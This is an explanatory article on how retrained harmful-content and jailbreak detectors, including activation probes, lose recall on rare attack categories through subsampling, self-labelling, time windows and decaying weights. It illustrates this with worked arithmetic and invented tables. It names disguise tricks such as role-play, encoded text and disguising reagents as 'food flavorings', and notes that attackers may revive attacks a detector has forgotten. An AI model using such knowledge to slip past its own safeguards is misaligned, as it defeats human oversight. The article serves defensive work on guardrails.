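# How retrained harmful-content and jailbreak detectors forget rare attack categories

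## How harmful-content detectors are built, updated and scored

A harmful-content detector is a classifier that labels text as harmful or benign. Companies that offer a language model to the public often run a detector beside it to block requests the company forbids and to catch jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model past its safety training. A detector used this way is called a "guardrail", and the language model whose inputs and outputs it screens is called the guarded model. Detectors become outdated, so their owners retrain them. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that the security company Sangfor runs in production. Its automated retraining system incorporated 14 new kinds of threat between April and June 2026.

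A new version of a detector can have a better average score than the old one and still miss an attack that the old one caught. Attacks with only a handful of training examples are plausibly the most likely to be forgotten this way, and the new misses are hardest to notice for these attacks because such rare categories barely affect the average.

### From text to verdict

Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, define a detector as a function f_θ that maps every possible prompt to 0 (benign) or 1 (malicious), where θ stands for the parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Their detector classifies only the prompt. *Llama Guard* (2023) used one model to classify both prompts and answers, and listed the harm categories in the model's instructions. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, from the AI company Anthropic, scored each answer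 together with its prompt. They had seen attackers get a guarded model to call chemical reagents "food flavorings", which made the answer look innocent to a detector given only the answer.

A detector usually produces a score first, then flags every input that scores above a threshold. In Sangfor's detector, the first token of output (a word or piece of a word) is the verdict, and the probability of that token serves as the confidence. Owners tend to set the threshold using benign traffic. Cunningham and colleagues chose theirs so that the detector would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Some detectors also have a middle label. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a "controversial" label that counts as unsafe in a strict mode and as safe in a loose one.

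A detector is scored on its recall (also called the true positive rate), which is the share of harmful inputs it flags, and its false positive rate, which is the share of benign inputs it wrongly flags. Neither rate means much alone, because a detector can achieve high recall by flagging nearly everything. Before its updates, Sangfor's detector had a recall of 97.38% on harmful prompts that used role-play as a disguise, but it also flagged 66.87% of benign role-play prompts.

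Large deployments may chain detectors. In one of the systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested, a detector that uses little compute screens all traffic and passes about 10% of it to a more accurate one. Developers can update either detector, and an attack that the first stops recognising never reaches the second.

### New disguises and new subjects

An attack category here means a group of harmful inputs that share either a disguise or a subject. Ming and colleagues build their whole system around this distinction. For example, a detector may already block a pupil's plainly worded request to a homework service for the answers to tomorrow's test. The same request written in classical Chinese has a new disguise. A plainly worded question to a bank's chatbot about how to start betting on baccarat has a new subject if the chatbot's owner has just decided to block help with gambling.

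To train a detector on a new disguise, such as classical Chinese, Ming and colleagues rewrite plainly worded harmful requests from ten categories in that style, so the examples cover all ten. They also rewrite harmless requests, so that the detector does not learn to treat classical Chinese as a sign of harm. For a new subject, they generate harmful examples on that subject only and pair them with benign ones on the same topic, such as material that discourages gambling.

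A category of either kind is rare if the data for an update contains few examples of it. Examples of some rare categories keep arriving in small numbers, while examples of others arrive in one burst, when a trick spreads on a forum, and then stop.

### Why owners retrain

The most familiar reason to retrain a detector is drift, a change over time in the inputs it receives. People share new jailbreaks and abandon old ones, and benign users change their habits. Piet and colleagues point out that retraining a frontier language model is slow and expensive, while a separate detector is cheap enough to retrain often. In their experiments, they retrained theirs weekly.

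A detector also has to be updated when the policy it enforces changes. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* explains that a conventional classifier has no access to the policy text and has to infer the rules from labelled examples, so new rules require new examples and new training. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how the company rewrote the rules behind the biology detector for Claude Fable 5, one of its language models, produced new training data from them, and retrained the detector. The company then checked that the new version still caught harmful content while letting more benign biology through.

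A policy update can change the correct label of a prompt, although Piet and colleagues assume that it never changes. A detector that stops flagging content the new rules permit has not forgotten anything. Anyone measuring forgetting across a policy change therefore has to relabel the old test examples first.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard avoids retraining by applying a written policy each time it classifies something. But OpenAI acknowledges in its *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled samples can still outperform the model, and that the model can take a lot of time and computing power to run. So retrained detectors are likely to stay in use for a while.

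The last reason is a new guarded model. Some of the detectors that Cunningham and colleagues tested are linear probes, which are small formulas that compute a score from the guarded model's activations, the internal numbers it produces while writing. A probe's weights fit one model's activations, so a new guarded model presumably needs a new probe, though the paper does not report such a swap. A detector that uses only text avoids this problem, but the new model's answers may be in a style unfamiliar to it.

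### How an update proceeds

Suppose the owner has gathered a batch of labelled data for each update so far, and let L_k(θ) be the detector's total error on batch k, as training measures it. Several of the common procedures amount to choosing parameters that make this sum small at update i:

w(0)·L_i(θ) + w(1)·L_(i−1)(θ) + w(2)·L_(i−2)(θ) + …

Here w(a) is the weight of a batch that is a updates old. The procedures differ in these weights and in where training starts.

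Cumulative retraining sets every weight to 1 and starts each round from the base model, the general language model that the detector is trained from. In Ming and colleagues' system, once staff confirm a new threat, the system generates about 4,000 examples of it and benign counterparts. It keeps every example that the current detector gets wrong or is unsure about, plus a sample of the easy ones, for a total of 50 to 70% of the batch. It adds these to everything kept from earlier rounds, trains a fresh copy of the base model on all of it, and tests the result before release. Because each round starts from the base model, the team can discard a bad round without affecting later ones.

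The usual complaint about full retraining is that it takes too much time and computing power. In *Catastrophic Forgetting Explained*, an account of malware detection at the security company Sophos, Schiappa says a full retraining there takes about a week, when an hour would be ideal. In *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach*, Ariffin, Haris and colleagues (2026) call full retraining infeasible for teams that watch network traffic, because the history of past traffic grows without limit. The complaint seems weaker for small text detectors such as Sangfor's, which has 1.7 billion parameters and a training step that takes around six hours on eight high-end graphics processors.

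In continued fine-tuning, the quicker method, the owner trains the deployed version further, mainly or only on the new batch. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) tested a detector updated this way, one attack at a time, and in one setting stopped each round as soon as the detector blocked 95% of the current attack. Without old examples in the training batch, old data has no direct influence on the new version, which retains what the detector learned earlier only where training leaves the relevant parameters roughly unchanged. Mixing some stored old examples into the new batch is called replay, the main remedy that Schiappa describes.

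Training on a recent window sets w to 1 for batches up to a certain age and to 0 for older ones. With a window of four updates, a category that last appeared five updates ago contributes nothing. Decaying weights reduce the influence of old examples gradually by setting w(a) = λ^a, with λ between 0 and 1. If λ is 0.5, an example five updates old counts 1/32 as much as a new one. Keeping a random fraction of the old examples has a similar effect on average, but a small category may lose all its examples by chance.

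A team that retrains a detector chooses separately how to weight the training examples and which model to start from, so the word "retraining" alone specifies neither. For example, the team can fine-tune the current version on a recent window of data, or train from the base model with weights that decrease as examples age.

### The table R(i,j)

Catastrophic forgetting is a large loss of performance on earlier data caused by training on later data. Ariffin and colleagues trace the first report of it to McCloskey and Cohen (1989), who saw it in small neural networks. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato introduced the standard way to measure it in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (2017). After each round of training, they tested the model on every task, old and new, and recorded the results in a table. For a detector, the table entry R(i,j) is the recall on category j after update i, measured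 each time on the same held-out examples of that category.

Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, turned the table into a measure of forgetting. In terms of recall, the forgetting of category j after update i is

F(i,j) = max over l < i of R(l,j) − R(i,j),

the best earlier recall minus the present one. A negative value means the detector has improved. The invented figures below follow a detector through three updates, each of which adds data on one category.

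| Recall (%) after | Encoded text | Role-play | Gambling help | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update 1 (adds encoded text) | 90 | 60 | 20 | 56.7 |
| Update 2 (adds role-play) | 95 | 92 | 25 | 70.7 |
| Update 3 (adds gambling help) | 55 | 90 | 94 | 79.7 |

After the third update, forgetting is 95 − 55 = 40 points for encoded text and 92 − 90 = 2 points for role-play. Gambling help has only just entered the training data, so the detector has had no chance to forget it. Judged by the last column alone, the detector would appear to improve with each update.

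Using the best earlier score as the baseline changes the measured loss slightly. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato instead compare the current score with the one right after the category's own update, which gives a loss of 90 − 55 = 35 points for encoded text. This leaves out the 5 points gained at update 2 and lost again at update 3. Chaudhry and colleagues also insist on measuring intransigence, which is how far a model falls short on its newest task compared with one trained on all the data together, because a detector that never learned anything new would get a perfect score for not forgetting.

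Ming and colleagues give a real table of this kind for seven successive versions of Sangfor's detector, but it reports F1 instead of recall. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flagged inputs that are actually harmful, so it can fall because the detector missed attacks or because it wrongly blocked benign prompts. Readers need separate recall and precision figures to tell which happened.

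### Losses with other causes

A rise in missed attacks may come from drift rather than forgetting. Drift is a change in traffic that makes a detector less accurate even if nobody updates it. Piet and colleagues measured it on a detector that they trained once and never updated. Running the old and new versions of a detector on stored inputs can separate the two causes. If the new version misses old examples that the old version still catches, the update caused the misses. If the old version does badly on this month's traffic, the cause is drift.

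A change in a detector's threshold can look like forgetting. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) varied the false positive rate allowed by one detector's threshold without changing the detector's parameters. Recall on 105 harmful requests was 68% at a 10% false positive rate, 24% at 1%, and zero at 0.1%. A team that tightened the threshold while updating a detector could easily mistake this kind of drop for forgetting. Comparing the old and new versions at the same false positive rate guards against this mistake, because it shows whether the new version still separates the attack from benign text as well as the old one did.

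An update can also make a detector wrong on inputs it used to get right, even if its average accuracy holds. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) calls these errors negative flips, and defines the negative flip rate as the share of all test inputs that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. Suppose the old version is right on 900 of 1,000 inputs, and the new version gets 40 of those wrong but corrects 50 of the old version's errors. Accuracy rises from 90% to 91%, with a negative flip rate of 4%. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) reports a high negative flip rate even when classifiers are retrained from the base model on old and new data together, though it studies classifiers in general, not harmful-content detectors.

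Whether flips amount to forgetting depends on how they are distributed across categories. Forty flips spread thinly over every category are closer to noise, but if all forty are encoded prompts, the detector may have forgotten how to detect that category. Tests for flips are useful because they show which of these has happened.

### How averages hide the loss

Suppose a category makes up 0.1% of harmful traffic, and an update cuts the detector's recall on it from 95% to 20%. Out of 100,000 harmful prompts, 100 belong to the category, and the detector now misses 80 of them instead of 5. Overall recall falls by 0.001 × 75, or 0.075 percentage points, so if it was 95% before the update, it is now 94.925%.

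No ordinary test would detect this drop in overall recall. A test set of 2,000 harmful prompts in natural proportions would contain about two from the category, and the sampling error on an overall recall of 95% would be about half a percentage point, more than six times the drop. If recall on the common attacks rose by a tenth of a point, the reported overall recall would increase.

Giving every category the same weight, which researchers call macro averaging, helps somewhat. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026), which measures how well detectors name the category of a harmful input, a fine-tuned version of Qwen3Guard's smallest model has an F1 of 69.83 when every example counts equally and 62.65 when every category does. A gap like this can appear when a detector does worse on small categories than on large ones. But a macro average can still hide a failure in a single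 category. With fifty categories, a drop in one from 95% to 20% would lower the average by only 1.5 points. Even with seven, the average can hide large differences. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (2026) gives Llama Guard 3 8B a macro F1 of 0.556, but its category scores run from 0.384 to 0.775.

The loss shows only in the category's own column of R(i,j), and only if someone has kept enough examples of that category to measure it. Two examples would be too few to detect a fall of this size, but a hundred would be enough.

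## How old attacks drop out of the training data

An attack category can be rare in the data used to retrain a detector even if the detector's owner once had plenty of examples of it. Attackers may have stopped using it. The owner may have deleted the conversations that contained it, kept only a sample of them, or mislabeled them. Hardly anyone has measured how often this happens to harmful-content detectors, so much of what follows is inferred from how published systems collect and select their data.

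### Attacks that stop working

Piet and colleagues say that successful jailbreaks keep changing because companies train new versions of their language models to resist known ones. Tests on OpenAI's older models show that the change can be sudden. *Do Anything Now* (2023) tried jailbreak prompts from online communities on successive versions of GPT-3.5. Prompts from the major communities did about equally well on the first two versions. On a later version, 1106, 70.9% of them succeeded less than 10% of the time, including those that had worked best before. The model refused even when the jailbreak contained a harmless question, such as what 1 + 1 is, so the researchers suspected that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard. Three prompts from smaller communities still worked more than 80% of the time.

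Other studies also found that attacks generally work less well on newer model versions. *JailbreakRadar* (2024) repeated a fixed set of attacks every two weeks, and all but one became less successful on GPT-3.5 after an apparent update in February. *JailMeter* (2026) compared 11 jailbreak methods on 12 Llama and GPT models and found that success generally fell with newer models, most clearly within a single model family.

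A prompt that no longer works presumably becomes rare in the logs, because people have little reason to keep sending it. How fast this happens is unclear. Privacy restrictions kept Piet and colleagues from using a model provider's traffic, so they simulated daily use of 76 jailbreaks from the votes each had received on a sharing website. Half of their simulated users choose according to total votes, so jailbreaks that were once popular remain in the simulated traffic long after interest in them has faded, and real attacks may disappear faster.

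Some ways of collecting data leave out failed attacks even while people are still trying them. Piet and colleagues built a second system, called active monitoring, to find new jailbreaks for human analysts. It looks only at prompts that drew a harmful answer. It caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that drew such an answer, but 81.5% of all attempts. The researchers argue that missing a jailbreak is no problem if the guarded model already resists it, which seems right as long as that model stays the same.

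### Attacks that work again

A newer model is sometimes easier to jailbreak than the one before it. *Robustness Over Time* (2023) found that version 1106 of GPT-3.5 resisted jailbreaks better than the newer version 0125. This is only weak evidence that old jailbreaks return, because the models are several generations old and lower overall resistance does not show that any particular prompt failed on 1106 and then worked on 0125. The same study found that a later version of GPT-4o mostly resisted jailbreaks better than its predecessors.

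Some attacks may still come back when a company fine-tunes the guarded model for its own purposes. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) cites a finding that even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety training. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), an opinion article from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative that contains no measurements, offers the explanation that later training changes the same weights that store the safety training.

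Old attacks may also become useful again as models become more capable. *JailMeter* reports that large models can be more susceptible to sophisticated prompts because they are better at carrying them out. Cunningham and colleagues measured how much two such jailbreaks reduce a model's performance. Both split a request into pieces and disguise the answer. Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% on graduate-level science questions without them, 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. A more capable model might lose less, which would make attacks once abandoned as useless worth trying again. Attackers may also bring back an old attack because they suspect that the detector has forgotten it.

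So a detector can forget an attack without anyone noticing or being harmed, as long as the guarded model resists it. The misses start to matter when the detector guards a new model that is vulnerable to the attack.

### What a new guarded model does to stored examples

Stored prompts remain just as useful after the guarded model changes, but stored answers came from the old model. If the detector also screens answers, its owner may want to send the old prompts to the new model and train on the new answers. But the new model will refuse many of the old jailbreaks, and refusals can't serve as examples of harmful answers. Replacing all the stored answers this way could therefore remove every harmful answer in a category from the training data in one update.

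The owner could avoid this by generating the answers with a model that has no safety training. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used such a model at Google DeepMind, but only to produce reference answers for judging whether an attack had succeeded. It is also unclear how much the difference in style matters. Cunningham and colleagues compared detectors guarding different Claude models and thought this had little effect on the result.

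Detectors that use the guarded model's activations have a more serious problem. In the simplest probe that Kramár and colleagues describe, the score of a text with n tokens is

(1/n) · Σ_j w·x_j,

where x_j is the list of activations at one layer for token j, and w is a list of weights of the same length. If the new model's layers have a different size, the formula cannot be applied at all. If the size happens to be the same, the numbers in a separately trained model still mean different things. The owner has to run every stored example through the new model, collect the activations, and fit a new w.

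Neither Google DeepMind's paper nor Anthropic's describes how to refit a probe after a model change. Anthropic must have done something like this, since Cunningham and colleagues first tested a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 and their production system has one for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind recommend saving activations to disk because this makes it faster to try new probes. Cunningham and colleagues instead recompute activations during training, because their probes use every layer and moving that much data takes longer than regenerating it. Saved activations can't be used to fit a probe to a new model, so an owner who saves them also has to keep the original text.

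A smaller change, such as fine-tuning, may leave an old probe usable. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) notes that earlier work had not tested this systematically. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* found that fine-tuning for safety shifts the error rates of an unchanged probe more than the same amount of general fine-tuning does. Unfortunately, safety training also makes old attacks disappear from the logs.

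The same study discusses probes that Das and Fioretto moved from a base model to its instruction-tuned version. The probes lost accuracy at most layers, and they advise retraining. But for this pair of models, the false positive rate at the old threshold changed by less than a factor of two. An owner who checked only that rate might decide not to retrain the probe, even if it had stopped catching some rare category.

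*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) tests probes that describe each input by how it relates to a fixed set of reference inputs, called anchors. In principle, the owner could refit these probes to a new model by running only the anchors through it, without rerunning the old examples.

### Examples that cost too much to keep

Running all the training data through a new model is expensive, so the detector's owner has a reason to leave some out. Kramár and colleagues found that including very long prompts made training their probes 22 times as expensive, so they trained most of their probes without any. A probe of a standard design trained this way missed 87.88% of attacks hidden in long prompts, compared with 1.34% when the same design was trained on long prompts.

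Leaving a category out is sometimes less damaging. Another of their designs averages the scores within short stretches of text and uses the highest average, so a long harmless passage cannot offset a short harmful one. It missed only 3.03% of the long attacks, though it had never trained on one.

Their training data also contained only 41 attacks spread over several turns of conversation, out of 3,175 examples, after what they call heavy subsampling. The probe they selected for further study missed 26.25% of these attacks and 8.58% of short ones. The shortage of examples probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they prompted to act as a detector without training it on this data, also missed more of the multi-turn attacks (13.51%) than of the short ones (8.58%).

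### Deleted logs and random samples

If a company deletes its logs after three months, an attack that arrived in one burst will be lost unless someone has copied it into the training data by then. The production systems described so far are less exposed to this because they don't rely on logs for most of their harmful examples. Cunningham and colleagues use synthetic data, and Kramár and colleagues use attacks that experts collected or generated. Ming and colleagues generate theirs from a written description of an attack and at least 30 samples of it, so an owner who keeps both can generate the rest again.

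Somebody has to notice an attack before examples of it can be added to the training data. To find new subjects in Sangfor's traffic, Ming and colleagues give each conversation a novelty score, which is its average distance from the ten most similar training examples. They group the most novel conversations into clusters and send a cluster to human reviewers once it has 30 conversations. A subject that comes up only 20 times would not reach the reviewers this way, though customers or Sangfor's own security staff might still report it.

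This score also misses cases where the detector has forgotten a category whose examples are still in the training set. The score depends on what is in the training data rather than on what the detector catches, so new prompts that resemble those examples receive a low score.

An owner who keeps everything may still train on a random sample to save time. If each old example has a probability f of being in the sample, the chance that a category with n examples loses all of them is

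(1 − f)^n.

For a category with ten examples and a sample of one in ten, the chance of losing every example is 0.9^10, or 35%. A detector owner with fifty categories of that size should expect to lose about 17 completely. Many of the others would be left with one or two examples, which may not be enough to learn from. With 30 examples in a category, the chance of losing them all is 4%, and with 100 it is negligible.

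An attack category can be lost permanently if the owner samples each update's training data from what was left after the last update instead of from the full archive. If a category has ten examples and each update samples half the data, a sample from the full archive misses the category about once in a thousand updates, and the category will probably be back at the next one. If the owner discards the unsampled half each time, an example has a 1 in 16 chance of surviving four updates, and the chance that all ten are gone by then is (15/16)^10, or 52%.

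### Keeping only the uncertain examples

Another way to save computing power is to train only on the examples that the current detector is least sure about, because the rest seem less useful. This can leave out old attacks that the detector recognises easily. If the next version is trained from the base model, it starts without the current detector's training on those attacks and may get no examples of them. The method also leaves out attacks that the detector confidently mistakes for benign prompts, so retraining doesn't correct those mistakes.

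When Piet and colleagues retrained their detector on only the most uncertain half of the data, its recall at a 1% false positive rate fell from 99.8% to 97.8%, slightly below the 98.0% of a detector they never updated. They used the detector's own predictions as labels, so it is hard to know how much of the fall came from wrong labels and how much from missing examples.

Ming and colleagues also keep requests that the detector misclassifies, which is safer in this respect. This works only because each rewritten request inherits the label of the original, so they know the correct answers.

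### When the detector labels its own training data

Human labelling is expensive, so some owners may use self-labelling instead. The current version of the detector classifies the new prompts, and the next version trains on those labels as if they were correct. An attack that the detector misses therefore enters the training data as a benign example.

Suppose ten copies of a new attack arrive in one week, each with a different harmful request inside, and the detector flags three of them. The training data now contains three copies labelled harmful and seven labelled benign. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the next version cannot tell the copies apart and gives them all the same score p, between 0 and 1. The usual training objective penalises it by −log p for each copy labelled harmful and −log(1 − p) for each copy labelled benign, for a total of

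−3 log p − 7 log(1 − p).

The training loss is smallest when the detector gives these copies a score of p = 0.3, the share labelled harmful. If the detector flags only prompts that score above 0.5, the retrained version misses every copy. Ten more copies arrive the next week, and all go into the data as benign. Only 3 of the 20 copies now have the right label, so the score that minimizes the loss falls to 0.15. The detector's score for this attack was uncertain at first, but it now indicates with fair confidence that the attack is harmless.

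If the detector had flagged eight of the first ten copies, the best score would have been 0.8. The next version would have flagged all the new copies, and the score would have risen to 0.9. In this simplified case, self-labelling raises a detector's recall on a category if it starts above the threshold and lowers it if it starts below. Real detectors can tell some copies apart and learn from similar attacks, so the effect should be less extreme.

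Older examples with correct labels can prevent the decline. If the training data also includes 20 older copies that people labelled as harmful, 23 of the 30 labels are right and the best score is 0.77, even though the detector flagged only three of the new copies. If subsampling has left only two of the older copies, 5 of the 12 labels are right and the best score is 0.42, below the threshold. A category that has already lost most of its examples is therefore more vulnerable to self-labelling.

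Initial recall can be low enough for this to happen. Piet and colleagues tested their detector on two kinds of machine-generated jailbreak, AutoDAN and GCG, that were absent from its training data. Among the attacks that drew a harmful answer, it caught 10% of the AutoDAN attacks and 14% of the GCG attacks. They did not retrain the detector on its own verdicts about these attacks, but if they had, most of the attacks would have entered the training data labeled as benign.

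Self-labelling is much safer when attacks change slowly and the detector's first version was trained on enough human labels, because each version then catches nearly all the attacks that arrive before the next update. These conditions held in the main experiment by Piet and colleagues, where self-labelling worked as well as using correct labels. But their recall figures combine all the jailbreaks in the benchmark, so a decline in a small category could go unnoticed.

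A detector that follows written rules could have a similar problem. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Uber with a list of allowed requests and a list of blocked ones. Before the system starts blocking requests, it monitors real traffic, and the team adds legitimate requests that were missing from the allowed list. If the team mistook an attack for a legitimate request at this stage, the system would have a rule for letting it through.

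To correct a wrong label, the owner needs evidence independent of the detector. A second classifier may not be enough because, as Ming and colleagues point out about a system called Lattice, an attack that the second classifier also misses goes undetected. Active monitoring checks the guarded model's answers instead, so it can find a successful jailbreak even if the detector missed it. But if the attack fails on the guarded model, there is no harmful answer to find, and wrong labels can keep accumulating until a new guarded model starts to give harmful answers.

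## What down-weighting old data does to rare categories

A detector can also get worse at catching an old attack if its owner gives older examples less weight, even when every example of that attack stays in the training data with the right label. Hardly anyone seems to have tried age-based weights on harmful-content detectors, so the detector figures in this section are illustrations that use invented rates, and the measurements come from other kinds of classifier.

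### Weights that shrink every week

Suppose the owner retrains weekly with decaying weights, so that an example k weeks old has the weight d^k for some d below 1. The training loss is then

L(θ) = Σ_i d^(k_i) · ℓ(p_θ(x_i), y_i)

Here x_i is the text of example i, y_i its label, k_i its age in weeks, p_θ(x_i) the detector's score for it, and ℓ the penalty for a wrong or uncertain score. With d = 0.9, an example loses a tenth of its remaining weight each week, so its weight halves every ln 0.5 / ln 0.9 ≈ 6.6 weeks.

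Now take a category that supplies r examples a week. This week's examples have a total weight of r, last week's rd, those of the week before rd², and so on. The sum is

r + rd + rd² + … = r/(1 − d),

or 10r when d is 0.9. A category with one example every two weeks (r = 0.5) therefore has a total weight of about 5, however many years the owner has been collecting.

Total weight measures how much influence a category has on the loss. If it doubles, a mistake on the category costs twice as much. But it says little about noise, meaning how far a handful of examples may misrepresent the attack as a whole. The usual measure for that is the effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted examples that would give an average as precise as the weighted one. If the examples have independent noise with variance σ², their weighted average has variance σ²·Σw²/(Σw)², so the effective sample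 size is

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw².

For the steady category, Σw² is r/(1 − d²), which gives

n_eff = r(1 + d)/(1 − d),

or 19r when d is 0.9. One example every two weeks gives an effective sample of 9.5. After two years the owner has 52 real examples of the category, and since noise falls with the square root of the sample size, down-weighting has made it √(52/9.5), or 2.3, times as large.

A common category with 500 examples a week has its effective sample cut by the same factor, from 52,000 to 9,500, which is still plenty. A rare category that arrives in a steady trickle doesn't lose influence relative to the others, because its share of the total weight stays at a thousandth of the common category's. It does become noisier, and its sample was already small enough for noise to be a problem.

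### A burst followed by silence

A category whose examples all arrive in one burst steadily loses weight afterward. Suppose 40 examples of a new trick arrive in one week and no more follow. With d = 0.9, their total weight starts at eight times that of the steady category and falls below it in week 20. It is 40 · 0.9^26 = 2.6 after 26 weeks and 0.17 after 52, or about a sixth of the weight of one new example.

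Their effective sample size is still 40, because they all have the same weight and the common factor cancels out of the formula. An owner who monitored only effective sample size would see nothing wrong. Total weight alone can also mislead. If the owner had a single example of an attack and multiplied its weight by 40, it would have as much influence as a fresh burst, but the detector might learn the quirks of that one prompt instead of the trick.

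In these figures, slower decay protects the burst. The third column gives the long-run value, which takes several years to reach when d is 0.99.

| d | Half-life (weeks) | Effective sample, one example every two weeks | Weight of the burst after 26 weeks | Weight of the burst after 52 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 0.12 | 0.0004 |
| 0.90 | 6.6 | 9.5 | 2.6 | 0.17 |
| 0.95 | 13.5 | 19.5 | 10.5 | 2.8 |
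| 0.99 | 69 | 99.5 | 30.8 | 23.7 |

A low total weight can change the detector's verdicts, depending on what else is in the data. Suppose the burst consisted of harmful requests in encoded text, and programmers then start sending harmless encoded text, one example every two weeks. Assume again that the detector cannot tell the two apart and gives them all one score. The best score is then the harmful examples' share of the combined weight. With equal weights, the score is 0.75 after 26 weeks and 0.61 after 52, and the harmless examples take 80 weeks to match the harmful ones in total weight. With d = 0.9, the score is 0.36 after 26 weeks and 0.03 after 52, and the totals match in week 21. If the threshold is 0.5, the detector has stopped flagging the attack by then, even though nobody has deleted or mislabelled any examples.

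The decay need not be exponential. Hentschel, Haas and Tian (2019), in *Temporally-Biased Sampling Schemes for Online Model Management*, discuss polynomial decay, which can fall quickly at first and still leave old data some influence. If the weight is 1/(1 + k), the burst has a total weight of 1.5 after 26 weeks, less than under exponential decay with d = 0.9. After two years, however, it still has 0.38, compared with 0.0007 under exponential decay. They cite an argument by Cohen and Strauss that the choice should depend on how important older data is and on time scales such as how long an earlier pattern takes to come back. For jailbreaks, that could be the time until the company releases a guarded model on which the old trick works again, which might be a year or more, so a half-life of a few weeks looks too short.

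### Deletion instead of small weights

An owner can also get exponential decay by randomly deleting stored examples. In the simplest scheme that Hentschel and colleagues describe, each update adds all new examples and keeps each stored one with probability p, so an example remains after k updates with probability p^k. With weekly updates and p = 0.9, each category has the same total weight on average as it would with d = 0.9.

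Sampling old examples and down-weighting them give the burst the same average weight, but they differ in two ways. After 26 weeks, sampling leaves about 2.6 examples at full weight, while down-weighting keeps all 40 at a low weight, so the effective sample size is about 2.6 instead of 40. Sampling can also lose the category altogether, because each update draws only from what the last one left. The chance that all 40 examples are gone is 7% after 26 weeks and 85% after 52. With down-weighting, the owner still has the examples and can raise their weights again.

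A time window deletes examples by age alone. If examples of a category arrive independently at an average rate of r a week, a window of W weeks contains none of them with probability

e^(−rW).

For a category with one example every ten weeks, the chance that a 13-week window contains no examples is e^(−1.3), or 27%. To bring that chance below 1%, the owner would need a window of about 46 weeks, and a single example is hardly enough to learn from anyway. *Contextual One-Class Classification in Data Streams* (2019), which covers data that mixes several contexts, derives the smallest window that contains a minimum number of examples from every context with a chosen confidence. It measures the window in examples, but the same idea works with weeks. To contain at least ten examples with 95% confidence, the window must be 157 weeks for a category with one example every ten weeks, but only about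 a day for a category with 100 examples a week. Real attacks tend to cluster, which makes empty windows more likely than the formula predicts.

For a steady category, d = 0.9 and a window of 19 weeks give the same effective sample size. For the burst, however, the window counts all 40 examples fully for 19 weeks and then ignores them, while the decaying weights still give them a total weight of 4.9 in week 20. Some methods combine decay with a window. *Towards Continuous Power Forecasting* (2026), on predicting energy use, describes replay in which the share of stored examples falls linearly with age over a fixed number of recent updates, and older updates get none. Over four updates, the shares would be 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%.

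Hentschel and colleagues object to sliding windows because old patterns can return after an interruption. They cite Twitter data in which almost a quarter of the top influencers had temporarily stopped tweeting, and a sliding window missed them. An earlier version of their work, *Temporally-Biased Sampling for Online Model Management* (2018), tested the objection on artificial data with 100 classes. In normal periods, half the classes were five times as frequent as the others, and in abnormal periods the ratio reversed. The researchers retrained a simple classifier on 1,000 examples, chosen by a window, by exponential decay or uniformly from the whole history.

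When the frequencies first changed, the error rose from about 18% to about 50% with all three methods. It soon fell to about 16% with the window and the decaying sample, but the uniform sample did not adapt. When the old frequencies returned ten batches later, the error jumped to 40% with the window but stayed near 15% with the decaying sample.

This result clearly favors exponential decay over a window, but it is a mild test of what happens to rare attacks, because the less frequent classes never disappeared and the old pattern was away for only ten batches. In a related test with a regression model, a 16-batch window was about as stable as the decaying sample when the pattern alternated every ten batches, though less accurate on average. When the pattern changed every 16 batches, the window became unstable again. Exponential decay has no such sharp limit, but with a half-life of 6.6 weeks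 it would not help much against an attack that returns after two years.

### Why one window cannot suit every category

A longer window gives more examples and less noise, but also more examples that no longer resemble current traffic. A simple model of the error on one category is

E(W) = s/√(rW) + cW.

The number of examples in the window is rW, s is the amount of noise in a single example, and c is the error that each additional week of age adds through drift. Setting the derivative to zero gives

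c = s / (2 · √r · W^(3/2)),

and therefore

W* = (s/2c)^(2/3) · r^(−1/3).

A category that is 1,000 times rarer needs a window 1,000^(1/3) = 10 times as long. Even with that window, the detector's error on the category is 10 times as large, because the error at the best window, W*, is 3cW*.

Suppose s is 1 and c is 0.001. A category with 100 examples a week has a best window of about 14 weeks and an error of 0.04. A category with one example every ten weeks has a best window of about 136 weeks and an error of 0.41. Using the 14-week window for both raises the error on the rare category to 0.87, while using the 136-week window for both raises the error on the common one to 0.14. A 43-week window is a tolerable compromise, with an error of 0.06 on the common category and 0.53 on the rare one. But an owner who picks the window by average accuracy will end up close to 14 weeks, because common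 categories account for nearly all of the average.

The model makes strong assumptions. It assumes that examples arrive steadily, that their noise is independent, that the detector learns each category only from its own examples, and that s and c are the same for every category. In practice, a detector that has seen one encoding may recognise a similar one, which makes a short window less harmful. Differences in the drift rate c probably matter more than this transfer. The r^(−1/3) result compares categories that drift equally fast, but some disguises, such as standard text encodings, hardly change, and many old tricks may not drift at all. When c is close to zero, the best window is as long as the archive.

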